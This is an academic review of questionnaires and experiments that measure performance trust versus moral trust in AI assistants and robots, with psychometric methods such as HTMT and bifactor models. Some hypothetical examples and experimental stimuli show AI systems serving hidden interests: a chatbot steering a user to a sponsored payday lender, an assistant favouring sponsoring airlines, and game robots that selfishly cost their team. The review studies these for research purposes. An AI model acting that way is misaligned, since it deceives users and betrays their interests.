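Scores on the short form nevertheless depend partly on moral information. In a further study of 180 people, those who read about an assistant with high integrity gave it higher scores on the three statements than those who read about one with low integrity. People can agree or disagree with "I can trust the AI assistant" for any reason, including a moral one. Leaving out moral items is therefore not enough to measure performance trust alone. Researchers need statements that are all about performance, such as the eight performance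 items of the MDMT.

The Trust of Automated Systems Test, a nine-item scale from 2020, combines how well people think they understand a system with how well they expect it to perform, although these are separate things.

### Moral trust and affective trust

Some questionnaires instead divide trust into cognitive trust, which rests on evidence about what the other party is like, and affective trust, which rests on an emotional response to them. People can arrive at moral trust either way. A chatbot might console a customer in money trouble and then recommend a sponsored payday lender. The customer could feel cared for and have high affective trust in the chatbot until they found out about the sponsorship. People might also be sure that a curt tax program is honest without feeling any warmth toward it.

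Researchers disagree about whether moral qualities such as benevolence and integrity belong to affective or cognitive trust. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) cites one team that used them to measure affective trust and another that classed them as cognitive.

Their own questionnaire is a semantic differential, in which respondents place a system between two opposite adjectives, such as "apathetic" and "empathetic". They tested 33 pairs on 151 people, who read scenarios about human and AI agents such as a study tutor or a self-driving taxi. The final version has 27 pairs, 18 for cognitive trust and 9 for affective trust.

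The moral words ended up in several places:

| Where the words ended up | Moral words | Some of the other words there |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | honest, fair | reliable, competent, rational |
| Affective trust | altruistic | empathetic, patient, cordial |
| Removed | sincere, benevolent, well-intentioned | likable, promising |

Shang and colleagues removed words that were too closely related to both factors. This is a sensible way to get two distinct scores, but it discards some of the words that best describe moral trust. A word related to both factors may also belong to a third that a two-factor analysis can't identify.

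A later experiment supports this possibility. Shang and colleagues had 168 people read conversations with an assistant about a Wi-Fi problem and a personal conflict. They used ChatGPT to write the assistant's replies, varying how competent and how caring it seemed. Participants rated the assistant on the new questionnaire and on the moral items of the MDMT. This time the ratings formed three factors, and the third consisted mainly of moral words such as "ethical", "principled" and "candid". Sun and colleagues' survey also supports this possibility, since affective trust formed a separate factor from benevolence and integrity.

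The affective ratings significantly predicted how much people trusted the assistant overall, but the moral ratings did not. However, the assistant had nothing to gain from giving bad advice about Wi-Fi, so people had little reason to doubt its honesty. The result may not apply to an assistant that earns commissions.

Warmth can also raise scores meant to measure something else. In a smaller study by the same team, 44 people compared two replies to a user who felt lonely, one warm and one not. The warm version raised affective trust by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, and cognitive trust by 0.80. The cognitive score includes "competent" and "honest", but the warm reply gave no particular evidence of either quality. If a friendlier chatbot gets better moral ratings, researchers should check whether people have learned anything about its morals or simply like its tone.

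### A scale for people's own language models

Most of these studies used descriptions, videos or prepared conversations. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, instead asked 752 people in the United Kingdom about the language model they used most. All of them used it almost daily or relied on it significantly.

The PT-LLM-8 questionnaire has eight statements that begin "I trust my primary LLM will…" and continue with, for example, "provide unbiased and fair responses" or "perform well across different topics and situation". People answer from 0 to 10. The topics come from TrustLLM, a framework for testing the actual trustworthiness of language models. One of TrustLLM's eight dimensions is machine ethics. The researchers replaced it with compliance with laws and regulations because they could not find a wording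 for machine ethics that people could answer reliably.

All eight statements formed a single factor, with an alpha of .90. Ratings of factual accuracy correlated at .67 with ratings of fairness and at .61 with ratings of performance across topics. If users had judged performance and morals separately, accuracy should have correlated more strongly with the other performance statement than with fairness.

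The respondents know the system they are rating, so their answers deserve some weight as evidence against the distinction between performance trust and moral trust. But the questionnaire was not a strong test. It has only one statement per topic, and every statement starts with "I trust", which may encourage people to repeat their overall opinion. "Unbiased and fair responses" can also mean good output as much as good character. Most regular users have chosen their model and kept using it, so few are likely to think it skilled but dishonest.

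The scale's eight statements also leave out whether the model puts its user's interests first. The one about truthfulness concerns information that is "factually accurate and reliable", which the flight-booking assistant could provide while still favouring sponsors.

Answers to single statements can still show differences that the total score would hide. The average was 5.93 for handling personal data securely and 7.95 for performing well across topics. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest looking at individual answers when a particular dimension matters. They also describe the Trust-In-LLMs Index, a short questionnaire from 2025 that measures closeness and reliance. Closeness is a form of affective trust, so that index has no moral score either.

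### Which scale to choose

| Scale | Items | Moral content | Evidence | Systems rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choung and colleagues | 11 | Separate score from six items | Two groups in exploratory analysis | AI technologies |
| Jian scale | 12 | Three openly moral items, mixed with the rest | Two factors, trust and distrust; responds to performance and integrity | Vehicles, chatbots and apps in videos or descriptions |
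| Short form by McGrath and colleagues | 3 | None | Responds to performance and integrity; predicts intention to use | Described virtual assistant |
| Shang and colleagues | 27 | Divided between cognitive and affective trust | Two factors, correlated at .78 | Described agents and prepared chatbot conversations |
| Yankouskaya and colleagues | 8 | Fairness, safety, privacy and lawfulness in one total | One factor | Users' own language models |

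For a general chatbot, a scale with separate moral and performance scores is the best default. Choung and colleagues' 11 items are short enough for most surveys, and the MDMT gives more detail. Shang and colleagues' nine affective pairs are worth adding if the chatbot has a warm personality or acts as a companion, to see how much of its moral score might come from its manner. The PT-LLM-8 suits a survey that tracks opinion on privacy or safety, if researchers report the eight answers separately.

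A moral score matters even more for an agent that spends a user's money or sends messages on their behalf. The score should cover benevolence as well as honesty, because the agent could follow every rule and still serve someone else's interests. None of the studies in the table had people hand such an agent a real task. Until one does, researchers would be prudent to add a direct question about the conflict of interest, such as "Do you trust this assistant to pick the best flight for you when another airline pays it a commission?" Where people must answer repeatedly, researchers could use the three-item form and follow any sharp drop in scores with a longer questionnaire.

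Performance items are usually enough for a narrow tool, such as software that transcribes speech or finds cracks in pipes. Moral trust items are also needed if the tool's task affects people with competing interests. For example, loan applicants have good reason to ask whether a program that only scores applications is fair.

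## Checking in the ratings that the two kinds of trust are distinct

A questionnaire with separate scales for performance trust and moral trust produces two scores even if respondents have only one overall opinion of the AI. Before interpreting a gap between the scores, researchers need to check that the ratings support separating them. They first compare statistical models with different numbers of factors, then test whether the factors in the best model are distinct enough to treat separately.

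### Comparing models with one, two or more factors

The simplest model has one factor, meaning that a single opinion of the system accounts for every answer. A two-factor model puts the performance items on one factor and the moral items on another. More detailed models might have a factor for each of the MDMT's five dimensions. A model fits well if it closely reproduces the correlations between items in the data.

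Besides RMSEA, where lower is better, researchers often report the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better a model fits the data than one in which no items correlate. Its maximum is 1, and values above .90 or .95 usually count as good.

Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, compared factor models of 479 people's answers to ten statements. A one-factor model fitted badly (CFI = .767, RMSEA = .179). A model with three factors, for the AI's capability, warmth and transparency, fitted much better (CFI = .967, RMSEA = .071). These respondents clearly had more than one opinion about AI, although none of the three factors is moral trust as such.

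Better fit is not enough to justify separate scores. In a large sample, two factors can fit significantly better than one even if they correlate at .95, because .95 is still less than 1. *The dimensionality of trust relevant constructs in four institutional domains*, a set of studies on trust in institutions, reports that models with a separate factor for each concept fitted best in every study, yet in one study 12 of the correlations between factors were above .9. When two factors correlate that strongly, you can predict someone's score on one very accurately from their score on the other.

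### The Fornell-Larcker rule and the HTMT

Claes Fornell and David Larcker proposed a rule in 1981 that requires each factor to explain more of the variation in its own items than it shares with the other factor. The first quantity is the average variance extracted (AVE):

AVE = (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²) / k

Here k is the number of items on the factor, and each λ (lambda) is one item's standardised loading. Squaring a loading gives the share of variation in that item's ratings that the factor explains. Two factors pass if

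φ² < AVE of the performance factor, and φ² < AVE of the moral factor,

where φ (phi) is the correlation between the factors. Papers often take square roots and check that φ is below the smaller √AVE.

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) needs only the correlations between items:

HTMT = c / √(p × m)

In this formula, c is the average correlation between a performance item and a moral item, p between two performance items, and m between two moral items. The ratio estimates how strongly the two kinds of trust would correlate if the items measured them without error. The usual upper limit for treating the two as distinct is .90, and stricter researchers use .85.

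Suppose performance items correlate at .80 with each other, moral items at .70, and items across the two scales at .45. The HTMT is .45 / √(.80 × .70) = .45 / .748, or about .60, so the scales pass. If the correlation across the scales is .68 instead, the HTMT is about .91 and they fail.

The Fornell-Larcker rule leads to the same conclusions here. When all items on a scale load equally, the scale's AVE equals the average correlation between its items, so the two AVEs are .80 and .70. The rule then allows the factors to correlate at no more than √.70, or about .84.

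The tests can also disagree, because the Fornell-Larcker limit depends on the quality of the items. In the survey by Lai and colleagues, the capability factor had an AVE of only .468, so it would fail if its correlation with any other factor exceeded .68. Capability and transparency failed this rule, but their HTMT of .708 was well within the HTMT limit. Two distinct judgments can therefore fail the Fornell-Larcker rule because their items are weak.

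The choice of limit can also change the result. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a study of an AI translator, the HTMT between trust and anthropomorphism (seeing the AI as like a person) was .871, which passes at a limit of .90 but fails at .85. The researchers also found that the model fit significantly worse when they fixed the correlation between the two at exactly 1, and they concluded that the concepts were distinct but closely related.

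A test of whether the correlation is below 1 is much easier to pass. In *HTMT2*, Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021) give an example with an HTMT of .945. The upper end of its confidence interval, calculated from 999 random resamples of the data, was .99. The scales therefore pass the test against 1 but fail at the fixed limits of .85 and .90. The fixed limits are more useful for someone deciding whether to report two trust scores, because two scores that correlate at .945 will rarely lead to different conclusions.

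The HTMT also assumes that all items on a scale load equally. Roemer and colleagues remove this assumption by replacing the ordinary averages with geometric means, which requires all the correlations to be positive. This can make a small difference near the limit. If three moral items load at .9, .7 and .5, the performance items all load equally, and the true correlation between the factors is .89, the ordinary HTMT is slightly more than .90, while the revised version is .89.

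### What the MDMT's correlations show

Malle and Ullman report that the MDMT's subscales often correlate above .50 and that principal components analysis usually yields only two factors, not four or five. These results support the broad performance and moral scores more than the finer dimensions. If a system scores higher on Ethical than on Transparent, for example, that may not mean people think it is principled but not candid.

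"Often above .50" is hard to interpret alone because it could describe quite different correlations once measurement error is taken into account. Random error in the answers weakens the correlation between two scores, and dividing that correlation by the square root of the product of their alphas corrects for this. If both subscales have an alpha of .80, an observed correlation of .50 becomes about .63, well below the usual limit, and an observed correlation of .72 becomes .90.

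Principal components analysis also doesn't test a two-factor model against a one-factor model. The HRI Scale Database records no follow-up test of factor structure, such as a confirmatory analysis, in the paper on version 2. Even the two broad scores do not always separate. Researchers studying framing effects on judgments of social robots merged all 16 items of version 1 into one score.

### Ability, integrity and benevolence in an AI assistant

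*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In July 2026, the researchers had 270 Reddit users in the United States install a browser extension that showed an "AI Assistant" panel on a page about updated COVID-19 vaccines. The assistant only summarised the post for some participants, while for others it also tagged the topic and checked facts. About half the participants also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output. The researchers prepared the text in advance with Claude, so everyone in the same group saw the same output.

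Participants then rated statements from 1 to 7. Five were about ability, such as having "the expertise needed to analyze the Reddit post". Three were about integrity, such as "This AI assistant is honest", and three were about benevolence, such as "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind".

Mao and colleagues treated ability, integrity and benevolence as three separate factors, in a model that also included perceived intelligence, anthropomorphism and how many functions the assistant seemed to have. The model fitted well (CFI = .968, RMSEA = .056), and every pair of factors passed both tests of discriminant validity. The largest HTMT was .676, between ability and integrity. The HTMT was .636 between integrity and benevolence and .514 between ability and benevolence.

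| | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (1 to 7) | 5.40 | 4.81 | 4.14 |
| Link with perceived intelligence | .651 | .493 | .364 |
| Link with anthropomorphism | .015 | .071 | .335 |

The links are standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations higher a trust rating tends to be when one predictor is a standard deviation higher and the other stays the same. People who thought the assistant more intelligent rated it higher on all three kinds of trust, especially ability. At the same level of perceived intelligence, people who saw the assistant as more like a person thought it more benevolent but not reliably more honest or capable, a difference that a single trust score would not have shown.

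The average ratings suggest that people thought the assistant was more skilled than devoted to their interests. However, the three scales use different statements, and some may be easier to agree with than others. For example, a person might agree that the assistant can analyse a Reddit post but hesitate to say that any software has their "best interests in mind".

The results fit a simple division into performance and moral trust less neatly, because integrity was slightly closer to ability than to benevolence. One likely reason is that the integrity scale includes the statement "This AI assistant provides unbiased information", which partly describes how good a summary or fact-check is. By contrast, integrity and benevolence correlated at .966 in the study by Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst. Whether integrity and benevolence belong in one moral score seems to depend on which statements people rate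 and which system they rate.

The links with perceived intelligence also need caution, because its scale includes "Incompetent/Competent", which is almost the same as ability, and "Irresponsible/Responsible", which could be a moral judgment. Mao and colleagues also measured everything in one survey and acknowledge that "unmeasured general evaluations" could affect the links. Neither the extra functions nor the explanation reliably changed any of the three trust ratings, so the evidence for separate judgments is only correlational. The assistant had no sponsor or other conflict of interest, so people had little information for rating its morals.

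### Surveys that disagree about moral trust

The survey by Sun and colleagues in China and the United States produced a similar figure, an HTMT of .633 between competence and the factor for benevolence and integrity. The two factors correlated at .662, which also passes the Fornell-Larcker rule, but perhaps only narrowly. The published AVE for benevolence and integrity is .589, which allows a correlation of up to .77, but the squared loadings in the same table average only .463, which allows up to .68.

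The statements on the moral factor are also rather specific, and several concern confidentiality and tact, such as whether the AI would keep the user's worries private or criticise the user in front of other people. Someone could easily tell these qualities apart from competence without having an opinion on whether the AI is honest.

The items "The AI is deceptive" and "The AI behaves in an underhanded manner" loaded on the perceived risk factor instead. That factor was more closely related to competence (HTMT = .604) than to benevolence and integrity (HTMT = .431). Sun and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that people separate competence from discretion and goodwill, but weaker evidence that they separate competence from honesty.

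Lai and colleagues, by contrast, found that statements about benevolence and integrity mostly did not separate from statements about competence. They began with 14 statements, including three about competence, three about benevolence and two about integrity. In an exploratory analysis of 455 people's answers, one benevolence statement joined a factor about warmth and emotional understanding, but the other two and both integrity statements joined the competence factor. The researchers removed these four statements, so their final questionnaire has no item on honesty.

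This is evidence against the distinction, but the test had weaknesses. Only two statements measured integrity, which is very few for a separate factor. They covered truthfulness and non-deception, and people may judge a chatbot's truthfulness mainly by whether it gets facts right. Asking about an assistant that gives accurate prices but favours sponsors would separate the two kinds of trust better than asking about generative AI in general.

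In the researchers' own interviews, students and teachers also raised moral objections. One person distrusted generative AI because developers had trained it on artists' work without permission. Lai and colleagues treated copyright, privacy and accountability as concerns surrounding trust rather than parts of it. A questionnaire that leaves out such concerns cannot show whether they would form a moral factor.

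All three statements in their transparency factor begin with "I would trust generative AI tools more if" and then name an improvement, such as providing sources. A person who distrusts AI completely could agree with all three. The shared wording probably helped the statements form their own factor, so the good fit of the three-factor model does not mean that people made three separate judgments of the AI they actually used.

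### Whether the structure holds across cultures and kinds of agent

Factors that appear in one group may not appear in another, and even when they do, the same score may mean different things. Measurement invariance is evidence that a questionnaire works in the same way across groups. Researchers test it by requiring more and more features of the model to be equal:

| Step | What is equal across groups | What researchers can then compare |
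|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The general structure |
| Metric | The loadings | How trust relates to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts, or expected ratings at the same level of trust | Average levels of trust |
| Residual | The amount of error in each item | How precisely the items measure trust |

A questionnaire passes a step if the model fits almost as well as it did in the previous step. Sun and colleagues allowed the CFI to fall by at most .010 and the RMSEA to rise by at most .015. Their four factors and the loadings held in both China and the United States, but the researchers had to let some of the intercepts differ between the countries. In the comparison between men and women, the questionnaire passed every step.

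Different intercepts can create a false gap between countries. Suppose Chinese and American users have the same moral trust in an assistant, but the Americans find it odd to say that an AI "would want to listen" and rate that statement one point lower. With five statements on the scale, their average moral score would be 0.2 points lower. Researchers can allow for this difference in a model, but not if they simply average the answers.

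Invariance matters at least as much when the groups being compared rate different kinds of agent. Malle and Ullman designed the MDMT for humans, robots and AI, but it would fail the first step of invariance testing if "reliable" belonged with moral trust when people rated a human colleague and with performance trust when they rated a robot.

A word like "authentic" could cause a subtler error. People might rate a chatbot lower than a human adviser even if they consider the two equally sincere, because the word sounds strange for software. A researcher who found average moral scores of 5 for the adviser and 3 for the chatbot would then overestimate the difference in trust.

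A good test would have large groups rate a human travel agent, an airport robot and a chatbot that all recommend the same flights. The "Does Not Fit" option would complicate the analysis, because if many people choose it for the robot's moral items, most of the remaining ratings will come from people who think moral words suit robots. The questionnaire might work equally well for all three agents among these people but not among everyone else.

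### A general good impression

Even when two factors pass every test, the correlation between them needs an explanation. One possible explanation is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality, such as fluent writing, raises ratings of unrelated qualities, such as honesty.

Researchers can model a general impression in two ways. In a higher-order model, it affects performance trust and moral trust, which in turn affect the ratings. In a bifactor model, it affects each rating directly, alongside a more specific factor:

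rating = aG + bS + error

Here G is the general factor, S is the specific factor for that kind of trust, and a and b are the item's loadings on them. The two factors are uncorrelated, so S contains only what G does not explain. If G accounts for nearly all the variation that items share, a single trust score loses little information.

The worked example shows that passing the HTMT test of discriminant validity doesn't rule out a substantial halo effect. If a general impression affects performance and moral trust equally, the share of variation it explains in each equals the correlation between the two. An HTMT of .60 is then compatible with a general impression that explains 60% of the variation in each kind of trust, and an HTMT of .91 with one that explains 91%.

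The evidence for a strong general factor is clearest in ratings of people. Lee, Alarcon and Capiola (2022), in *I Think You Are Trustworthy, Need I Say More?*, had 484 workers in the United States rate their supervisors on 28 statements from two widely used trust questionnaires. They compared several models, including these:

| Model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | .80 | .09 |
| Two factors: cognitive and affective | .85 | .08 |
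| Three factors: ability, benevolence and integrity | .85 | .08 |
| Bifactor: a general factor plus the same three | .92 | .06 |

In the bifactor model, the general factor accounted for 76% of the variation the items shared. Benevolence added 10%, integrity 8% and ability 4%. Lee and colleagues concluded that people mostly answered according to a general view of their supervisor, and that researchers interested in overall trustworthiness could reasonably use a single score.

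One result seems to contradict this. The general factor explained none of the variation in how often workers admitted to harmful conduct at work, such as covering up mistakes. Adding the three specific factors raised the share explained to 43%, and of the three, only integrity significantly predicted such conduct. This looks like strong evidence that a separate moral judgment matters.

However, the specific integrity factor depended almost entirely on two statements, which had loadings of .72 and .76. No other statement loaded above .17 in either direction. Both statements had reversed wording, such as describing the boss as "not very consistent". Workers who tend to agree with whatever they read would therefore rate their boss poorly on these two statements and also admit to more misconduct. The result may reflect this tendency, and Lee and colleagues accept that a flaw in the scales could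 be responsible.

More of the variation in the ratings of the Reddit assistant could come from separate judgments. A higher-order factor could reproduce the three correlations that Mao and colleagues found between ability, integrity and benevolence. It would explain about 80% of the variation in integrity, 56% in ability and 47% in benevolence. Three correlations are too few to test whether such a factor exists, but even if it does, it would leave about half of the variation in ability and benevolence unexplained.

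A general factor may also have causes other than a halo effect. People who trust technology more may give any assistant higher ratings. In a survey where people rate different assistants, some assistants may really be both more accurate and more honest than others. People may also reasonably infer one quality from the other. Each of these would make performance and moral ratings rise and fall together.

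Malle and Ullman reply that correlated scales can still respond differently to new information, as the scales did in Ullman's dissertation. Most systems give people no reason to separate skill from honesty, so the scores can correlate highly in ordinary use even if people are making two separate judgments. But this reply makes the distinction hard to disprove with correlations alone, because a supporter can always say that the situation that would separate the scores has not yet arisen. To test the distinction, researchers need to state in advance what information should change one score more than the other, and then check whether it does.

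## Testing by experiment whether each kind of trust moves on its own

A survey alone cannot show why performance and moral ratings rise and fall together. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to receive different information about a system. The groups then differ on average only in that information, so a reliable difference in their ratings is caused by it. Researchers can also present combinations that people seldom notice in ordinary use, such as an assistant that does its job very well but cheats its users.

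### The ideal experiment

The best design varies competence and moral conduct independently and measures both kinds of trust. Suppose researchers show each participant one of four versions of the flight-booking assistant, chosen at random, and get these invented average scores from 0 to 7:

| Version of the assistant | Performance score | Moral score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate fares, loyal to the customer | 6.0 | 5.5 |
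| Accurate fares, favours sponsors | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Wrong fares, loyal to the customer | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Wrong fares, favours sponsors | 2.6 | 1.7 |

The effect of accuracy on a score is the average for the two accurate versions minus the average for the two inaccurate ones. Accuracy raises the performance score by 5.8 − 2.8 = 3.0 and the moral score by 4.0 − 3.2 = 0.8. By the same calculation, loyalty raises the moral score by 3.0 and the performance score by 0.4. Each factor mainly affects the score it was meant to change, but also has a smaller effect on the other.

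If one general impression produced both scores, accuracy and loyalty could affect them only through that impression, so the ratio of the effect on the performance score to the effect on the moral score would be the same for accuracy and loyalty. Here accuracy affects the performance score almost four times as much as the moral score, while loyalty affects the performance score less than a seventh as much as the moral score. The participants must therefore be making two judgments. These judgments are not independent, because independence would require accuracy's effect on the moral score and loyalty's effect on the performance score both to be zero or too small to matter.

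To show that a spillover is negligible, researchers can use an equivalence test, in which they choose the smallest effect that would matter and test whether the true effect is smaller. A non-significant result is not enough, because a small experiment can easily produce one even when the effect is large. If the true spillover is zero, researchers would need about 860 people across the four versions to have an 80% chance of confirming that it is below 0.2 standard deviations.

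The two faults should also be similarly serious. If wrong fares cost customers £5 and disloyalty costs them £200, they may react more strongly to disloyalty only because they lost more money.

### Changing what people know about a robot

In their 2019 experiment, Ullman and Malle changed one attribute of a described robot at a time. They recruited 798 people and excluded 39 for low-quality answers. With four scenarios, four attributes and a change for better or worse, the experiment had 32 conditions of about 25 people each. In the airport scenario, the robot selected suspicious travellers for full-body pat-downs, and then changed in one of these ways:

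| Attribute | Robot at first | Change for the better | Change for the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Completes its task 7 times out of 10 | 10 times out of 10 | 4 times out of 10 |
| Capable | Selects travellers | Does so by itself | Does so only when a supervisor prompts it |
| Ethical | Follows most airport procedures | Follows all of them | Disregards them |
| Sincere | Selects travellers | Communicates the reason | Does not communicate the real reason |

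Ratings on all four MDMT subscales shifted with whether the robot had improved or got worse. Across all the changes combined, the direction of change explained 43% of the variation in how far people moved their Reliable ratings and 39% for Capable, but only 17% each for Ethical and Sincere.

Information about the robot's ethics clearly affected both performance subscales, and information about its reliability had at least some effect on both moral subscales. The change in reliability explained 6% to 24% of the variation, depending on the subscale, and the change in ethics explained 13% to 23%.

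Part of this spillover probably comes from the wording. A security robot that disregards airport procedures is breaking rules, but it is also doing its job badly. The same would be true of a robot that took bribes to wave travellers through. A robot that caught every dangerous passenger but lied about what it did with their personal data would make it easier to separate moral failure from poor performance.

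The other two changes, to information about capability and sincerity, each explained at most 3% of the variation in any subscale, including the one it was meant to affect. Participants may have seen waiting for a supervisor's prompt as sensible caution, and people may not expect airport security to explain whom it searches. These two changes are therefore a poor test of whether people distinguish capability from reliability, or sincerity from ethics.

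The changes in the 16 ratings nevertheless formed two components. One contained all eight performance items and explained 35.2% of the variation, and the other contained all eight moral items and explained 29.4%. Someone who lowered their rating for "skilled" was especially likely to lower their rating for "consistent" too. The same pairs of subscales moved together whether the robot improved or got worse. Ullman and Malle called this partial support for the idea that there are several kinds of trust, because the two broad scores also responded quite similarly.

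The later experiments in Ullman's dissertation, with human agents as well as robots, took a similar approach. Korpan doubts that a questionnaire developed from descriptions works reliably when people interact with a robot.

### Robots that fail or cheat at the same cost

A search game from the University of Massachusetts Lowell gives people something closer to an interaction, and the two kinds of failure in it have equally bad consequences. The research group proposed the game in 2021. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2022) describes the original version, played on a flat grid, and a new one set in a simulated office.

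A person and a robot search for objects, and each object changes the team's score, the finder's own score or both:

| Object on the grid | Object in the office | Team score | Finder's own score | Meaning when the robot collects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold star | Fire extinguisher | +100 | 0 | No violation |
| Red circle | Fire | −100 | 0 | Performance violation |
| Pink triangle | Life potion | −100 | +100 | Moral violation |

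The player cannot see what the robot collects. In each of ten rounds, the player decides whether to add the robot's score to the team's or discard it, and only then finds out what the robot did. This decision measures reliance. After the last round, the player fills in the MDMT.

The clumsy robot and the selfish one both lose the team 100 points, so the size of the loss can't explain a difference in trust. But a teammate who loses the team 100 points every round is equally undependable whatever the reason, so ratings on a performance item such as "dependable" might fall just as far for the selfish robot as for the clumsy one. Items such as "skilled" should separate the two robots better.

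The performance violation is also somewhat ambiguous. Trivedi and colleagues expected players to attribute the red circles to poor performance because the robot gained nothing from them. A player who sees only the scores might suspect sabotage instead, especially if the robot makes the same mistake ten times.

About 100 people had played the grid version online by 2022. Trivedi and colleagues report a preliminary finding that the moral violation had a significant effect on trust, but they give no figures. Even a larger overall drop after the moral violation would only show which violation lowers trust more. To show that the two kinds of trust are distinct, the researchers would have to compare how each violation affects each trust score.

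*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) compared the effects of moral and performance violations. People worked online with a robot that repeatedly committed one type or the other. After each violation, the robot apologised, denied fault, gave an explanation, offered compensation or stayed silent. The moral violations did more damage to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with the robot again. Compensation was the most effective response, raising trust and willingness while reducing discomfort.

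In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf tested apology, denial and compensation in a laboratory. Integrity violations reduced moral trust more, while competence violations affected performance trust. One general impression cannot easily produce this crossed pattern, and the participants had met a robot, not just read about one. The pattern is better evidence of two distinct judgments than a drop in moral trust alone. However, it does not show that either score stayed the same when the other kind of violation occurred.

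### A small experiment with a humanoid robot

Jelínek and Fischer (2023), in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, had people play a guessing game with a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. The robot described or mimed a word, and the person could win a chocolate by guessing it. Each person filled in the MDMT after each of five stages. The robot first showed its skill, then referred to objects in the room, explained its limitations, broke the person's trust by being mean or playing against them, and finally apologised.

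Moral trust was significantly lower after the robot's bad behaviour than in the first stage (p = .003), while performance trust was not (p = .07). The sample is too small to conclude that only moral trust fell. The researchers had to leave out ten of the 24 participants because of technical problems with the robot.

With 14 people, a p-value of .07 for the drop in performance trust corresponds, in an ordinary two-sided paired test, to a drop of about 0.53 standard deviations of the individual changes. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost no change to a drop of about 1.1. Moral trust fell by about 0.98 on the same measure, so performance trust could have fallen just as far. An experiment with 14 people has only about a 40% chance of detecting a drop of half a standard deviation, and it would need 34 people to have an 80% chance.

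To show that moral trust fell further than performance trust, Jelínek and Fischer would need to calculate the difference between the two drops for each person, then test whether the average difference was above zero. Comparing the two p-values isn't enough, because two effects can be nearly the same size even if only one is significant.

The experiment also had two problems that a larger sample would not have fixed. All participants went through the stages in the same order, so boredom or repeated questionnaires could also have affected the later ratings. A robot that plays against its teammate also gives bad clues, so participants could reasonably lower its performance score.

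### A Chinese label and an American label on the same chatbot

The best evidence that moral trust can change on its own comes from a 2026 study of language models' perceived national origin. Ningzhi Liu, Yannic Hinrichs and Jonas Kunst introduced the same chatbot to some people as American and to others as Chinese. The sample of 403 adults, who took part in April 2026, matched the United States population on age, sex and ethnicity.

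Each participant read about a "state-of-the-art" new language model, called either DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one, and rated their trust in it before talking to it. The questionnaire, by Choung and colleagues, gives a "human-like trust" score for benevolence and integrity and a "functionality trust" score for competence.

The Chinese label lowered human-like trust by 0.26 standard deviations (p = .009) and left functionality trust almost unchanged (p = .976). Liu and colleagues' equivalence test ruled out a difference in functionality trust of 0.28 standard deviations or more. By a Bayesian measure, the data were about 20 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one.

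The limit of 0.28 is slightly larger than the 0.26 drop in human-like trust, so the equivalence test alone leaves open whether the label lowered both scores by the same amount. But with 403 people, the 95% confidence interval for functionality trust extends only about 0.20 either side of zero, which excludes a drop of 0.26. If people's two scores correlate at around .6, the difference between the label's two effects is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

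The result does not show which moral quality people doubted, because Liu and colleagues merged benevolence and integrity into one score based on their factor analysis. Americans may have thought a Chinese chatbot would be less honest, or less concerned for people like them.

The introduction may also have made functionality trust harder to change. It described both chatbots as being at the forefront of their country's AI research, which gave people a direct reason to think either one was competent. It included nothing comparable about honesty or goodwill, so the label could affect those judgments more. An introduction without this praise might have produced a gap in functionality trust as well.

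Liu and colleagues had predicted that the Chinese label would lower perceived competence too, so they did not expect the two scores to diverge. A replication that predicts this result in advance would be stronger evidence. The label also described the chatbot's origin, not anything it had done, so some people may have been rating a company or a government rather than the chatbot.

After rating the chatbot, each person debated it for three rounds. The topic was either whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid. In every group the chatbot was really GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the person's initial view. People's average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25 to 36 on a scale from 0 to 100.

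The label did not detectably change this shift, and the equivalence test ruled out an effect of 0.28 standard deviations or more. The label also had no detectable effect on how often people conceded a point or argued back. Liu and colleagues conclude that people can withhold social trust from a rival country's AI and still accept its arguments.

Moral trust may still affect persuasion. Suppose each additional standard deviation of human-like trust made people 0.3 standard deviations more persuadable. The label's effect of 0.26 on trust would then change persuasion by about 0.08 standard deviations, far too little for an experiment of this size to detect. To test the link properly, researchers would need something that damages moral trust much more than a foreign name does, such as evidence that the chatbot had lied.

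The two scores may also predict different behaviour. Among people who discussed surveillance with the "Chinese" chatbot, those with more functionality trust moved further towards its view, while those with more human-like trust moved less. Only about a quarter of the sample was in this group, and the researchers call the pattern tentative. Such opposite effects can also arise by accident when a model includes two closely correlated predictors.

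### When a smarter machine seems more moral

Liu and colleagues varied something close to an AI's morals and measured how competent people judged it to be. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, mostly did the reverse, testing in nine experiments with 3,895 people whether those who learn that an AI is intelligent also expect it to be moral. They started from the orthogonality thesis, the claim in AI safety that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goals, so intelligence alone is no evidence of good ones.

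In one experiment, 695 people read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Experts had supposedly found the AI or the man to be extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. People expected the intelligent ones to be more moral, and the moral ones to be more intelligent.

In the next experiment, 739 people first rated either an AI or a man named Tom, described as low in intelligence or morality. They then read that this quality had drastically increased, through a breakthrough in machine learning for the AI or a new pill for Tom. The published coefficients imply that greater intelligence raised the AI's morality rating by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale and Tom's by about 0.2. Greater morality raised the AI's intelligence rating by about 1.0 point and Tom's by about 0.55. For the AI, the two effects were about the same size.

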